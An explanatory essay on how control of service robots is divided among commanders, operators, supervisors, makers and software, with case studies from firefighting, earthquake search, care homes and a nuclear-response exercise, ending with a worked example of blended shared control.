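# Who directs service robots in disaster relief, elder care and construction

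## What it means to direct a robot

A service robot is a robot that does useful work for people outside factory production. Fire crews send tracked vehicles with hoses into burning buildings, nursing homes use machines that help lift residents out of bed, and contractors run excavators with nobody in the cab. The excavators are service robots whether a person drives them from a distance or they drive themselves, though they look the least like robots of the three.

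Few of these machines run entirely on their own, and few are tools in the way that a shovel is a tool. People direct them, often several people at once, with software doing part of the directing. Asking who "controls" such a robot therefore tends to get a muddled answer. It is easier to ask about four decisions:

1. What job does the robot do?
2. In what order does it do its jobs?
3. How does it move?
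4. When does it stop?

A different person or program can hold each kind of control over a robot. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a hospital where a fleet of robots makes deliveries while one remote operator watches and steps in when necessary. In a hospital like that, managers might choose the job, a scheduling program might queue the deliveries, navigation software might steer the robots, and the remote operator might be the only person able to stop them.

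Engineers already describe robot activity in layers much like these. Zhou and her co-authors divide it into goals (tidy the kitchen), subgoals (wash the dishes), actions (grab, carry, open) and motions (extend the arm, rotate the wrist). Stopping has no layer of its own in their scheme, since a person can halt a motion, abandon an action or cancel the whole job. It still deserves separate treatment because the person who can stop a machine is often neither the one who chose its job nor the one who drives it.

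### The parties

Whoever commissions the robot, such as a fire service, care home or building contractor, decides what it is for. An operator controls its movements. A supervisor watches one or more autonomous robots and can intervene. Robotics papers often call this person an operator too, which is confusing because watching a robot and driving one are very different jobs. The robot also affects the person it serves, such as an older or disabled person whom a care robot lifts (the care recipient), and bystanders, who have not agreed to take part but may be standing within reach of a moving excavator bucket.

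The maker's role in directing a robot is easy to overlook because it ends before the work starts. The maker's engineers choose the robot's top speed, the conditions under which it stops itself, and who gets a stop button.

Software can decide who handles a problem even when people do all the skilled work. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) reports a trial with a humanoid nursing-assistant robot called IONA and two people, one supervising remotely and one on site. When the robot failed, a program chose which of the two should fix it, using an estimate of each person's abilities that it updated after every repair. With this method, the pair resolved significantly more failures within the time each failure's urgency allowed.

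### Four decisions in one lift

Suppose a care home has a robot that lifts residents from bed into a wheelchair, and an old woman with weak legs wants to get up. (Real nursing-home lifts differ in how much of what follows they automate.)

In a care home, the manager who buys a lifting robot decides that it will lift residents. The caregiver on shift decides when to use it for a particular resident instead of having two colleagues lift her by hand. The resident can refuse, though how much her refusal counts depends on the home.

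If three residents of a care home want a robot to help them get up at eight, one of them has to go first. The caregiver may choose who, or follow a rota that the manager drew up. A home with several robots could leave the order to a scheduling program. A resident who has to wait until nine no longer decides for herself when to get up.

To move the woman, the caregiver places the robot's arms under her back and knees and holds down a button. The motor controller then sets the path and speed, within limits the manufacturer's engineers fixed long before.

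The caregiver can stop the lift by letting go of the button, and a force sensor may also stop it. The woman being lifted can stop it only if the maker put a switch within her reach, or if the caregiver hears her say that it hurts. A sudden halt may also be wrong, since it would leave her hanging in the air if she were halfway up. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) makes the same point about crews and their vehicles. It says people must be able to override or shut down a robot that presents a risk, and the shutdown must not itself do harm. For a lift, that probably means lowering her slowly, even in a power cut.

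### From joystick to supervision

Four modes of control come up again and again, and all of them concern mainly how the machine moves.

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls the robot's movements from a distance, usually through cameras and a joystick. In shared control, the person's commands and the robot's own commands combine during the task, sometimes by a mathematical formula. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, compare shared control to riding a horse, where the rider keeps a loose rein on a familiar path and leaves the footwork to the horse, but tightens the rein on difficult ground to guide each step. In variable autonomy, control passes back and forth between person and robot during a task. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and watches while the robot carries out the movements itself.

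How a robot is controlled doesn't determine who chooses its job. The same incident commander (the officer in charge of an emergency response) may decide where to send both a teleoperated robot and a self-driving one.

Passing control from a robot to a person takes time, even in good conditions. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that tightens bolts and a human who takes over through a force-feedback device when the bolt driver fails. Over 20 trials, an experienced operator took 3 to 10 seconds to gain effective control after stopping the robot. The operator then finished the job in all but one trial, in which the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice. A ten-second delay would matter much more with a person under a moving load than it does in bolting.

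Supervisors also have to judge when to step in, and people differ in this. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each saw a live map, camera feeds and status messages. Their task was to help the robot once per tunnel by setting a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to, though the interface also included an emergency stop. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they stepped in, so the timings are comparable. Novices stepped in earliest. People with more experience waited until closer to real failure because they knew the robot often freed itself. The designers defined real failure as being stuck for ten seconds.

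Only five of the 27 counted as experienced, so the result is tentative. It also doesn't show that the novices judged badly. Intervening too early in a tunnel loses some exploring time, but when a woman is in the air, it may be better to intervene too early than too late.

### Grading the automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers could divide the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels have stayed in use longer than the hardware. In the version that Hornbæk and colleagues print, the levels are roughly as follows.

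| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a set time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
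| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The step from level five to level six matters most for arguments about oversight. At level five, the robot acts only after a person approves, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". At level six, the person is "on the loop", watching with the power to intervene, and the robot goes ahead unless they do, even if they have fallen asleep.

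A single number can't describe a robot that is highly automated in some functions but not in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, a search robot in a smoke-filled building may build its own map (high automation in gathering) and mark warm shapes that could be people (a middling level in analysis), but let the crew decide where it goes next, and then drive itself there. A fire officer told only that this robot is "semi-autonomous" wouldn't know which of these functions the crew had to perform.

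The model also distinguishes systems that give advice from systems that take control. Hornbæk and colleagues use the example of systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. A system that recommends a climb but lets the pilot ignore the recommendation is at about level four for decision-making, while one that takes control if the pilot fails to act is somewhere between levels five and eight.

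Both schemes refer only to "the human" and "the computer", a gap that matters for service robots. In the care home, "the human" is a manager, a caregiver and a resident, who may want different things. At level five the computer waits for approval, but the scale doesn't specify whose.

### Why a person's presence is not enough

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument against relying on a person beside the machine, or at a screen, as a safeguard. Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and cockpits, but her argument applies to robots almost unchanged.

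Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People are left with an arbitrary set of other tasks, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may effectively be a beginner again. Yet takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what is currently going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has not had that time.

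Watching is no easier, as Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because a person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them.

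In the "out-of-the-loop" problem, a person who has only been watching loses track of the situation, notices trouble late and cannot respond properly. *Human control of AI systems* cites as examples the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Rio–Paris flight 447, where operators could neither identify the cause of the failure nor resolve it.

Controlled experiments measure the effects of automation better than accidents do. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software found aircraft on course for a conflict and moved one out of the way. For the rest, it only highlighted pairs flying at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to judge whether they would conflict and move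 one themselves. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. The students with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. This fits an earlier meta-analysis, summarised in the paper, which found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over.

The experiment tested students at a simulator rather than site supervisors, but it may well understate the problem. Software that misses one conflict in five gives people much more reason to stay alert than a machine that fails once a month.

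Some researchers doubt that people are inherently prone to this loss of attention. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that laboratories produce it by forcing people to keep an artificial vigil. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, takes the criticism seriously but reports the same decline outside the laboratory, among drivers of automated cars and in surveillance and military monitoring. That seems a sufficient answer here, since a supervisor watching a wall of camera feeds does much the same kind of monitoring.

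The remedies all have drawbacks. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift or practise on simulators, and she concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to shut themselves down wherever that is simple and cheap. An excavator on firm, level ground can perhaps do that. The lift with a woman in it is closer to her example of an aircraft in flight, which a person or machine has to stabilise before any shutdown. A machine can also work slowly enough for its supervisor to follow, but as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out, this loses some of the benefit of using it. The same review warns of the alternative, in which supervisors still carry out the steps of supervision but no longer judge for themselves.

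### Meaningful human control

The most developed account of what directing a robot might require beyond presence comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control and argued that they also apply to civilian machines.

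They call one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example is a program that correctly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The lifting robot could have the same defect. If it stops only when the load on its motors passes a limit, it will keep lifting a resident whose arm is painfully trapped with too little force to reach that limit.

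However, "the system" here includes the people in it. If a caregiver hears the resident cry out and lets go of the button, the robot and caregiver together respond to her pain. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a fence around a self-driving excavator serves a similar purpose.

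Tracking does not specify whose reasons a machine should respond to. They may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, and they may be bad ones, because a machine can be under meaningful control and still serve a wrongful purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say, however, that a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to its user's distress than a robot in a shop should.

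The other condition, tracing, requires that for anything the system does, at least one person who designs or uses it is in a position to understand what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her to account for them. This person need not be at the controls. Some writers on weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance in space and time, but only if the planners really understand the machine, which a procedure on paper cannot guarantee.

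Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding, and ordinary workplaces are likely to fall short of this. Suppose the engineer who built the lift knows that its sensor cannot detect a trapped arm, but assumes that the caregiver will watch for that. The caregiver accepts that she is responsible for the resident's safety, but believes that the machine will stop by itself if anything goes wrong. Each has only half of what tracing requires, even though the caregiver is competent, well-meaning and standing beside the bed.

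## Search and firefighting robots under incident command

Emergency services normally put one officer, the incident commander, in charge of everyone at the scene, so that someone is responsible for the whole operation. Every crew and machine follows that officer's plan.

The commander of a large fire delegates most of the detail. At 4:43 a.m. on 13 October 2020, Los Angeles firefighters answered a call to a burning shop building in the city's Fashion District and went straight in, which firefighters call an offensive operation. Some cut holes in the roof to let out heat and smoke while others took hoses inside. According to the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Major Emergency Fire Erupts in Downtown LA* (2020), the fire seemed to be out after about 40 minutes, but it had got into stacks of rolled fabric and spread next door. With more than 120 firefighters at the scene, the department split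 the operation into two branches, one for each building, both under the command of one assistant chief. In the second building the fabric blocked the hose crews, so that branch switched to a defensive operation, fighting the fire from outside. The first branch stayed inside and tried to save what it could.

After an earthquake or a building collapse, American rescuers work in a similar hierarchy. Searchers first check the damaged area and bring out anyone they can reach easily. The command staff then decide how to search inside the rubble. They may send dogs and handlers where the ground is safe. They may also send technical searchers with microphones and cameras, usually in pairs.

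Ground robots are part of the technical searchers' equipment. Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who had taken robots to 29 disasters, described their advantages in an interview with the news site The Conversation, republished by Robohub as *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021). Ordinary search cameras reach about 18 feet into rubble, while robots have gone more than 60 feet. Robots can also enter person-sized spaces that a team would have to spend hours propping up before going in.

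National agencies don't normally take over. In *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, Demaitre (2021) quotes Murphy as saying that all disasters are local, and that requests for help go up to the region, then the state, and finally the federal emergency agency. She also complained about drone companies that turn up uninvited, because they use up local resources and their aircraft can get in the way of helicopters. A robot team is supposed to wait for a request, do the job the commander assigns, and report back.

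### New York's robotics team

The Fire Department of New York has set up a team to operate its robots and drones. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) describes the team's four roles, which Mike Leo, a captain in the department, presented at a conference in March 2026. An operator drives the robot or flies the drone. A visual observer assists the operator and watches for hazards. A data specialist manages and stores the incoming feeds. An officer leads the team, interprets the data and reports to the incident commander.

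One person drives the robot, and an officer interprets its pictures and briefs the commander. This division is probably sensible, because steering by camera leaves the operator little attention for judging whether a crack in a wall matters. But it makes the commander dependent on the officer's interpretation. The commander may have a display to check it against, but not much time to study it while running an emergency.

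When a 24-inch steam main leaked near Grand Central Station, the department sent drones and a four-legged robot. The robot walked up to the leak, where the heat and pressure endangered people, and took thermal and other readings. Responders used these readings to identify the exact source, so repair crews could order the right parts. After a chimney collapsed down the side of a building in the Bronx, drones supplied thermal images and close-up views that helped responders judge the risk of a further collapse.

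The four-legged robot is a Spot, made by Boston Dynamics. Spot can operate autonomously, but the department bought its two for firefighters to control remotely, according to Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022). ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* counted only one emergency in which they were used between 2022 and early February 2026, a fatal garage collapse in 2023. The steam leak may have come later, or the station may not have counted it.

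Buying robots takes a fire department less time than building the rest of its robotics programme. In Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026), Leo describes a 14-year process.

### Snake robots in Venezuela

A much faster deployment began with a private citizen after two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan who works in technology in Atlanta, wanted to find anyone who could help. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that she asked Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which found a 2017 article about a snake-shaped robot that Carnegie Mellon University had used after an earthquake in Mexico City. She emailed Howie Choset, the professor whose laboratory builds the robots, and he replied.

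Choset's team was in Miami with the robots, waiting for a flight, within 24 hours of her request. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* gives the mission dates as 30 June to 3 July. The team worked in La Guaira, one of the worst-hit cities. The university later put the disaster's death toll at more than 5,000.

On the third day of the search, CBS News' *Venezuela to limit access to hard-hit La Guaira region* (2026) reported that La Guaira residents were looking for their relatives themselves because there were so few government rescuers. On 1 July, when the snake robots were already in the city, *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* (Saltman, Soares and Araujo, 2026) described survivors digging by hand while a government excavator stood idle for lack of fuel. Remotely driven earthmoving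 machines can clear ground too dangerous for a driver, but they would also have needed fuel.

It isn't clear who chose the sites for the robots, and different people may have chosen different buildings. Gonzalez said that rescue teams knew people were missing but not where in the debris to focus, and she hoped robots would help them set priorities. The university says its team worked with groups including the Venezuelan and Colombian Red Cross, the Mexican rescue team Topos, and volunteers, but it doesn't say who sent the robot to any particular building.

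Darwin Mick, a member of Choset's laboratory, drove the tethered robot from a distance, using controls that Stepler compares to those of a video game console. Rescue workers and civilians looked at the pictures from its front camera. Mick's colleague Nico Zevallos-Roberts, who speaks Spanish, helped the team talk to responders and families.

Equipment failed during the mission, and Mick repaired the robot as well as driving it. The university doesn't specify the faults, but it lists power, communications and transport among the things success depended on. The team was very small, and because Mick was both driver and mechanic, a long repair presumably stopped the search.

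La Guaira apparently had nobody like the New York officer, whose job is to interpret the pictures and pass on a finding. That could easily lead to mistakes, because recognising a person in a dusty, badly lit gap takes practice. But relatives who had watched the video themselves may have found the result easier to accept. Choset recalled sitting outside a building with a woman who didn't know whether her husband was alive.

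The team searched several sites and found no survivors, but it concluded that nobody was trapped in some of them. Ruling out buildings is valuable to crews with too few diggers, and the university says the team's findings helped the search crews and reassured families.

A place that looks empty on a snake robot's video may not be. The camera shows the spaces the robot can enter, and it might miss a person behind a slab. To learn how often such places really are empty, someone would have to compare the videos with what diggers later found.

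The robots started work six days after the earthquakes, so the lack of survivors is weak evidence about their usefulness. Kimberly Elenberg, a former Army nurse on the team, told Stepler that the opportunity to save lives decreases over time.

The earlier Mexico City deployment was smaller and also found no survivors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Snake Robot Used in Search for Mexico Quake Survivors* (2017), the team made two passes through one collapsed apartment building in late September 2017 and gave rescue workers the video. In the 2021 interview that Robohub republished, Murphy said that no search and rescue team anywhere had yet found a living person with a ground robot, and the Venezuelan mission didn't find one either.

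Murphy said these machines can also help the people who take the rubble apart. A structural engineer who can see inside the pile knows which side to start from and which piece to leave alone because pulling it would bring down the rest. Choset made a similar point to Ars Technica (2026), comparing his robots to minimally invasive surgery on a building.

### The RS3 in Los Angeles

Some robots do physical work as well as send back pictures. The Thermite RS3 is a tracked vehicle that weighs about 3,500 pounds and has a water cannon and a bulldozer blade. It can spray up to 2,500 gallons of water a minute, according to the Los Angeles Fire Department's *LAFD Debuts the RS3* (2020). Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* puts its flow at ten times that of a conventional fire hose. An operator can drive it from 900 feet away, using four cameras. One, on the nozzle, shows where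 the water is going, and another detects heat, which can help the operator find victims.

Los Angeles got the idea of using a firefighting robot from Paris. When Notre-Dame cathedral burned in April 2019, the Paris Fire Brigade withdrew firefighters from the blaze to avoid deaths and used Colossus, a 1,100-pound robot that looks like a small tank. The firefighters' association LAFRA says it took a firefighter's place in the weaker parts of the building. How much of the fire Colossus put out is unclear because it worked alongside human crews, but it impressed Ralph Terrazas, then the Los Angeles fire chief. FireRescue1's *From Paris to Los Angeles* reports that he called Wade White, the assistant chief in charge of supplies, and asked him to find out about "this robot that helped put this fire out".

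A charitable foundation paid for the Los Angeles robot. In *In-Kind Donation of Thermite RS3*, Terrazas (2020) asked the city's fire commissioners to accept the gift, which he valued at $277,671.58 with its plough. He listed its uses, including large commercial fires, oil refinery fires, hazardous materials, and barricaded suspects who start fires. The department would station the robot with firefighters certified in urban search and rescue and deploy it "at the discretion of the incident commander".

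The chief therefore set the range of jobs, and the incident commander picks from it at each fire. The RS3 came with no guidance on when a fire department should use it, so White formed a team of firefighters to write guidelines on which situations suited the robot, what limits applied, and who could operate it. The department also sent two members to the manufacturer's site in Maine for training and certification. White wanted certified operators so that they wouldn't hurt anyone or drive the robot somewhere that would destroy it.

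The Los Angeles Fire Department had planned to show the RS3 to the press on 13 October 2020, but sent it to the Fashion District fire first. Accounts of its role there differ. The department said the robot supported crews by clearing debris inside the structure with its blade so that firefighters could attack the fire more effectively. FireRescue1, relying on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the department pulled all units out of the buildings for fear of a collapse, and that the RS3 then pushed its way in and fought the fire from inside in place of a crew. The robot may have done both at different times.

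A month later, the department took the robot to a fire in Alhambra, a nearby city, and drove it into a basement loading dock that no firefighter could enter. It put thousands of gallons of water on the fire, then broke down because its engine had sucked in foam. White was unembarrassed and pointed out that nobody else in the country had used the machine this way. He and the manufacturer designed a snorkel so the engine could draw cleaner air from higher up.

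The Los Angeles Fire Department has since used its RS3 robot for other jobs. Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* describes a fire 154 feet inside a culvert, where crews sent in a robot so they could avoid the flames and toxic smoke. White told Scientific American that the RS3 had also dragged hoses up steep hills and pulled horses out of mud.

The most recent trade accounts suggest that the purpose of firefighting robots hasn't changed much. In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), published in October, Richard Diede writes that the Los Angeles department values its robots most for removing crews from exposures they might not survive, while still putting out the fire. Baker (2026), in *Firefighting Robots*, published in November, presents robots as a new tool for spraying water, clearing debris and moving through hazardous places. Both describe robots as a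 better tool for fire crews, without suggesting that they replace the crews.

### Withdrawing the crew but not the water

A commander with firefighters inside a weakening building normally has to decide whether to withdraw them. Their water is most effective near the fire, but if they stay, the roof may fall on them. If they spray from outside, the water may never reach a deep-seated fire, and the owner may lose the building.

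A robot like the RS3 also lets the commander withdraw firefighters and keep fighting the fire from inside. White said, "I can afford to lose one of these wonderful machines," and added that he could not afford to lose a firefighter. The robot should make withdrawal easier to order, because pulling people out no longer means giving up on the building. If commanders order it earlier, the robot could save lives even at fires where it puts out very little. That is plausible, but the evidence so far consists mostly of stories from fire departments and manufacturers, who have reasons to tell the successful ones.

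The new option also has limits that a commander needs to keep in mind:

- **Rescue.** An RS3 operator might spot a trapped person on the thermal camera, but the robot can't comfort or carry anyone. If people may still be inside, the old choice comes back.
- **Weight.** At full flow the RS3 delivers more than nine tonnes of water a minute. If the water doesn't drain away, it adds to the load on a building that may already be close to collapse.
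- **Breakdown.** At Alhambra the robot failed in a place where no firefighter could go. A commander who sends a robot somewhere like that can't count on a crew to finish its work.

Firefighters sometimes start work before the robot does. In November 2023, a fire broke out in a storage yard under a Los Angeles freeway. According to the manufacturer's account, Howe & Howe's *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023), the fire outside kept the RS3 from entering the underpass safely, and firefighters fought it with hand-held hoses for several hours. Once the way was open, the robot went in and dealt with flare-ups ahead of the excavation team.

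In September 2025, a burning aluminium plant in Oswego County, New York, became unstable, so the crews withdrew and sprayed water from ladders. They needed to know where the fire was hottest. Boston Dynamics' *Oswego County Uses Spot to Help Keep First Responders and the Community* reports that around midnight an official called the coordinator of the county's robotics programme to ask whether its Spot robot was available. The commander had already decided to withdraw the crews and wanted the robot to make the attack from outside more accurate.

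In these cases, the operator can stop the machine, and the commander can call off its job. But the operator depends on cameras and may not see a sagging beam that a firefighter beside the machine would notice. Somebody watching the building has to be able to reach the operator quickly, which is one good argument for New York's observer.

### Human error and the case for autonomy

In the interview that Robohub republished in July 2021, Murphy told The Conversation that human error accounted for 51% of robot failures during disaster deployments. Her group had looked at all the robots it could find in use, including its own. She didn't give the number of robots or failures in the interview, or explain what counted as human error, so the figure is best read as "about half".

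The share of failures caused by human error doesn't by itself show that disaster robots should drive themselves. People drive nearly all of these robots, so they have had most of the opportunities to make mistakes, and a self-driving robot would make its own. The places are also very hard to drive in. Murphy described gaps about as wide as the robot, where it can't turn around and has to reverse out, and floors that change from concrete to shag carpet to wet dust that behaves like mud. A driver who gets stuck there has made an error, but a better machine might have kept moving despite it. About half the failures had other causes, such as the foam in the RS3's engine.

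Murphy drew a different conclusion, telling Demaitre that the first phase of a response nearly always calls for teleoperation because searchers need a live picture while they look for victims and check the state of the structure. They don't want full autonomy at that stage, "if ever", but they would like robots that are easier to use. Her main reason was that nobody knows how to describe to a machine what it should look for. She had seen something unexpected at every disaster.

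She wanted shared control that works like horse riding, in which the person gives a direction and the robot places its own feet. She objected to handing over the looking and judging, not to automation itself. She would have welcomed automated footwork if it worked, but she doubted that standard methods for robot mapping and navigation could cope with confined spaces in rubble.

The case for autonomous firefighting robots is that people are in short supply and each remotely driven robot takes up an operator, while a large fire may need several robots. ASME's *Blaze-Battling Bots Ahead* describes research on robots that learn through rewards to divide up the work, for example by splitting into teams when there are several fires. This reduced the mental load on their operators. The researchers struggled to specify the rewarded behaviour closely enough that the robots wouldn't learn habits unsuited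 to a real environment, but loosely enough that they could discover better methods.

The US Forest Service uses remotely controlled aircraft to start fires that burn off fuel ahead of a wildfire. Dirk Giles, who manages the programme, told Scientific American that autonomous drones could protect their operators better by working further from them. Federal rules at the time kept operators within two miles of most such aircraft.

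The World Economic Forum's *These robo fire-fighters tackle blazes too dangerous for humans* (2019) describes two firefighting ground robots that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries demonstrated that year. One carries a water cannon, and the other lays a hose as it drives to a fire engine or another water source. At the time, the company had not announced whether anyone would use them.

A student team coordinated by Giuseppe Loianno of New York University won an international robotics competition with a much cheaper machine, which cost about $40,000 to $50,000 to build. It rolls into a room, sweeps the walls with a heat-sensing camera on the end of an arm, finds the hot spot and sprays it in a grid pattern. Nobody had tried it in a real fire when Scientific American wrote about it. Neil Sahota, an adviser to the United Nations on AI, thought the main obstacle was uneven and unexpected ground.

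Murphy and the supporters of autonomy are partly talking about different places. She was discussing the inside of a collapsed building, where a robot can barely move and may be looking for a hand under dust. The student robot searched an intact room for something hot, which is much easier to specify. Murphy drew a similar distinction when she warned that robot competitions held in mostly intact structures test the wrong things for search and rescue. Robots will probably work autonomously in warehouse fires sooner than in rubble.

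Even at a warehouse, "find the hottest thing and spray it" is a poor instruction if the hottest thing is burning magnesium, which reacts violently with water. Terrazas listed combustible-metal fires among the RS3's jobs. A robot that responds only to heat can't decide against using water, as a person who knows what the building contains could. It would fail the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven for the same sort of reason as the program that looked for snow instead of wolves.

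Most researchers seem to want robots to have some autonomy while people keep control. *The State of the Art in Ground Robotic Complexes*, a review of firefighting robots, calls for greater autonomy "within a framework of meaningful human control". Experimenters have tested one possible approach, variable autonomy, in a simulated nuclear accident.

Software may help make the incident commander's decisions before it can guide robots reliably through rubble. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a wildfire platform that a team there is developing with advice from firefighting experts. The platform is meant to combine data from many sources and quickly generate the best response. A system like this would propose which jobs to do and in what order, while people or remotely driven machines could still do them. The commander would presumably have to approve the plan but will have little chance to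 check it in the middle of a wildfire, so Bainbridge's objection applies here as much as in a control room.

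## Sharing control of a robot at a nuclear accident site

Radiation limits how long anyone can work near a damaged reactor, so robot operators must work mostly from a distance. In 1977, Germany's nuclear companies and research centres founded Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), an emergency organisation for such work. It keeps a team on call day and night, with ground robots, drones and a truck with a control room supplied with filtered air.

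*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day KHG exercise in Karlsruhe in which the researchers took part as trainee operators. KHG's robots had no autonomous functions, so the exercise tested only teleoperation. After trying to do the work this way, the researchers recommended variable autonomy.

### The Karlsruhe exercise

KHG appoints a head of operation, who draws up the plan, is responsible for the safety of crew and equipment, and can intervene while a robot is working. One operator drives each robot. The main machine in Karlsruhe was Telemax, a vehicle with extendable flippers, four cameras and a jointed arm. A small camera robot followed it on a cable so that Telemax's operator could also see the vehicle from outside.

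The trainees warmed up by driving Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a dimly lit gazebo, where they had to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and let a steel ball run down it. The main mission was in a mock-up of a contaminated room. The operator hooked a wire loop over the door handle, then backed the robot up while moving the arm to pull the door open. A steep ramp behind the door required the flippers. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, standing in for a radioactive source, take the lid off a shielded container, put the object in, and then do everything in reverse to get out.

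This took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed a team member to talk them through getting the robot out. The team member was standing near the robot as a safety spotter, which nobody could have done in a real accident.

Chiou and colleagues concluded that the demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poor performance. The operator had to interpret delayed, badly lit pictures from cameras with a narrow view while doing the difficult job of moving a many-jointed arm by hand. Tired operators made many unnecessary movements.

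That conclusion rests on the researchers' own experience, notes and informal conversations. They avoided more formal methods to keep from interfering with the exercise, and they didn't compare trainees with KHG's professionals, who would presumably have wasted less effort. But the conclusion agrees with earlier field reports, and the work is unlikely to be less stressful in a real emergency.

Better cameras and maps would help operators see, but operators would still have to control movements such as hooking a wire over a door handle and reversing the robot. This is the main reason the researchers want software to take over some of the driving. They don't recommend full autonomy, because accident sites are unpredictable, there are legal and ethical objections, and emergency organisations distrust technology they haven't tested thoroughly. Some crews have driven robots with autonomous functions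 entirely by hand.

Under variable autonomy, an operator could let the robot drive itself along a clear corridor while she studies the camera images, switch on steering assistance in a narrow passage, and take full control for a delicate movement or an unforeseen failure. KHG's professional operators told the researchers they wanted autonomy introduced gradually, in roughly this way. Nobody tried variable autonomy in the exercise, so the exercise is better evidence for the problem than for this remedy. Software has also improved a great deal since 2022, which weakens the argument based on unpredictability more than the one based on trust.

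### Blending two commands

Steering assistance is a kind of shared control. Its simplest form is a weighted average of two commands:

u = α·u_robot + (1 − α)·u_human

Here u_human is the operator's joystick command, u_robot is the command the navigation software would give on its own, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The weight α ranges from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the software does.

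Suppose a robot is approaching a doorway on its left. The operator, working from a delayed picture, steers left at 10 degrees per second. The software has measured the doorposts with a laser and calculates that the robot should turn at 20. If α, the weight given to the software's command, is 0.4, the robot turns left at 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 degrees per second. The correction helps the robot turn towards the doorway, and the operator may not notice it.

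To help, the software needs the operator's intended destination, which it often has to infer from the joystick and the map. Suppose she has seen steam coming out of another doorway, on the right, so she steers right at 10 degrees per second. The software has inferred that she wants the left doorway and still commands 20 to the left. Counting left as positive, the combined command is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 degrees per second. The robot turns slightly left while she steers right, and may well hit the wall between the two doorways.

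The table shows what happens if she reacts, or if the engineers choose a different weight. All turns are in degrees per second, and 20 is the fastest turn either side can command.

| Situation | α | Software | Operator | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aim for the left door | 0.4 | 20 left | 10 left | 14 left |
| Software aims for the wrong door | 0.4 | 20 left | 10 right | 2 left |
| Operator pushes the joystick fully right | 0.4 | 20 left | 20 right | 4 right |
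| Joystick fully right, more weight on the software | 0.8 | 20 left | 20 right | 12 left |
| Gentle steering, less weight on the software | 0.1 | 20 left | 10 right | 7 right |
| Operator lets go of the joystick | 0.4 | 20 left | 0 | 8 left |

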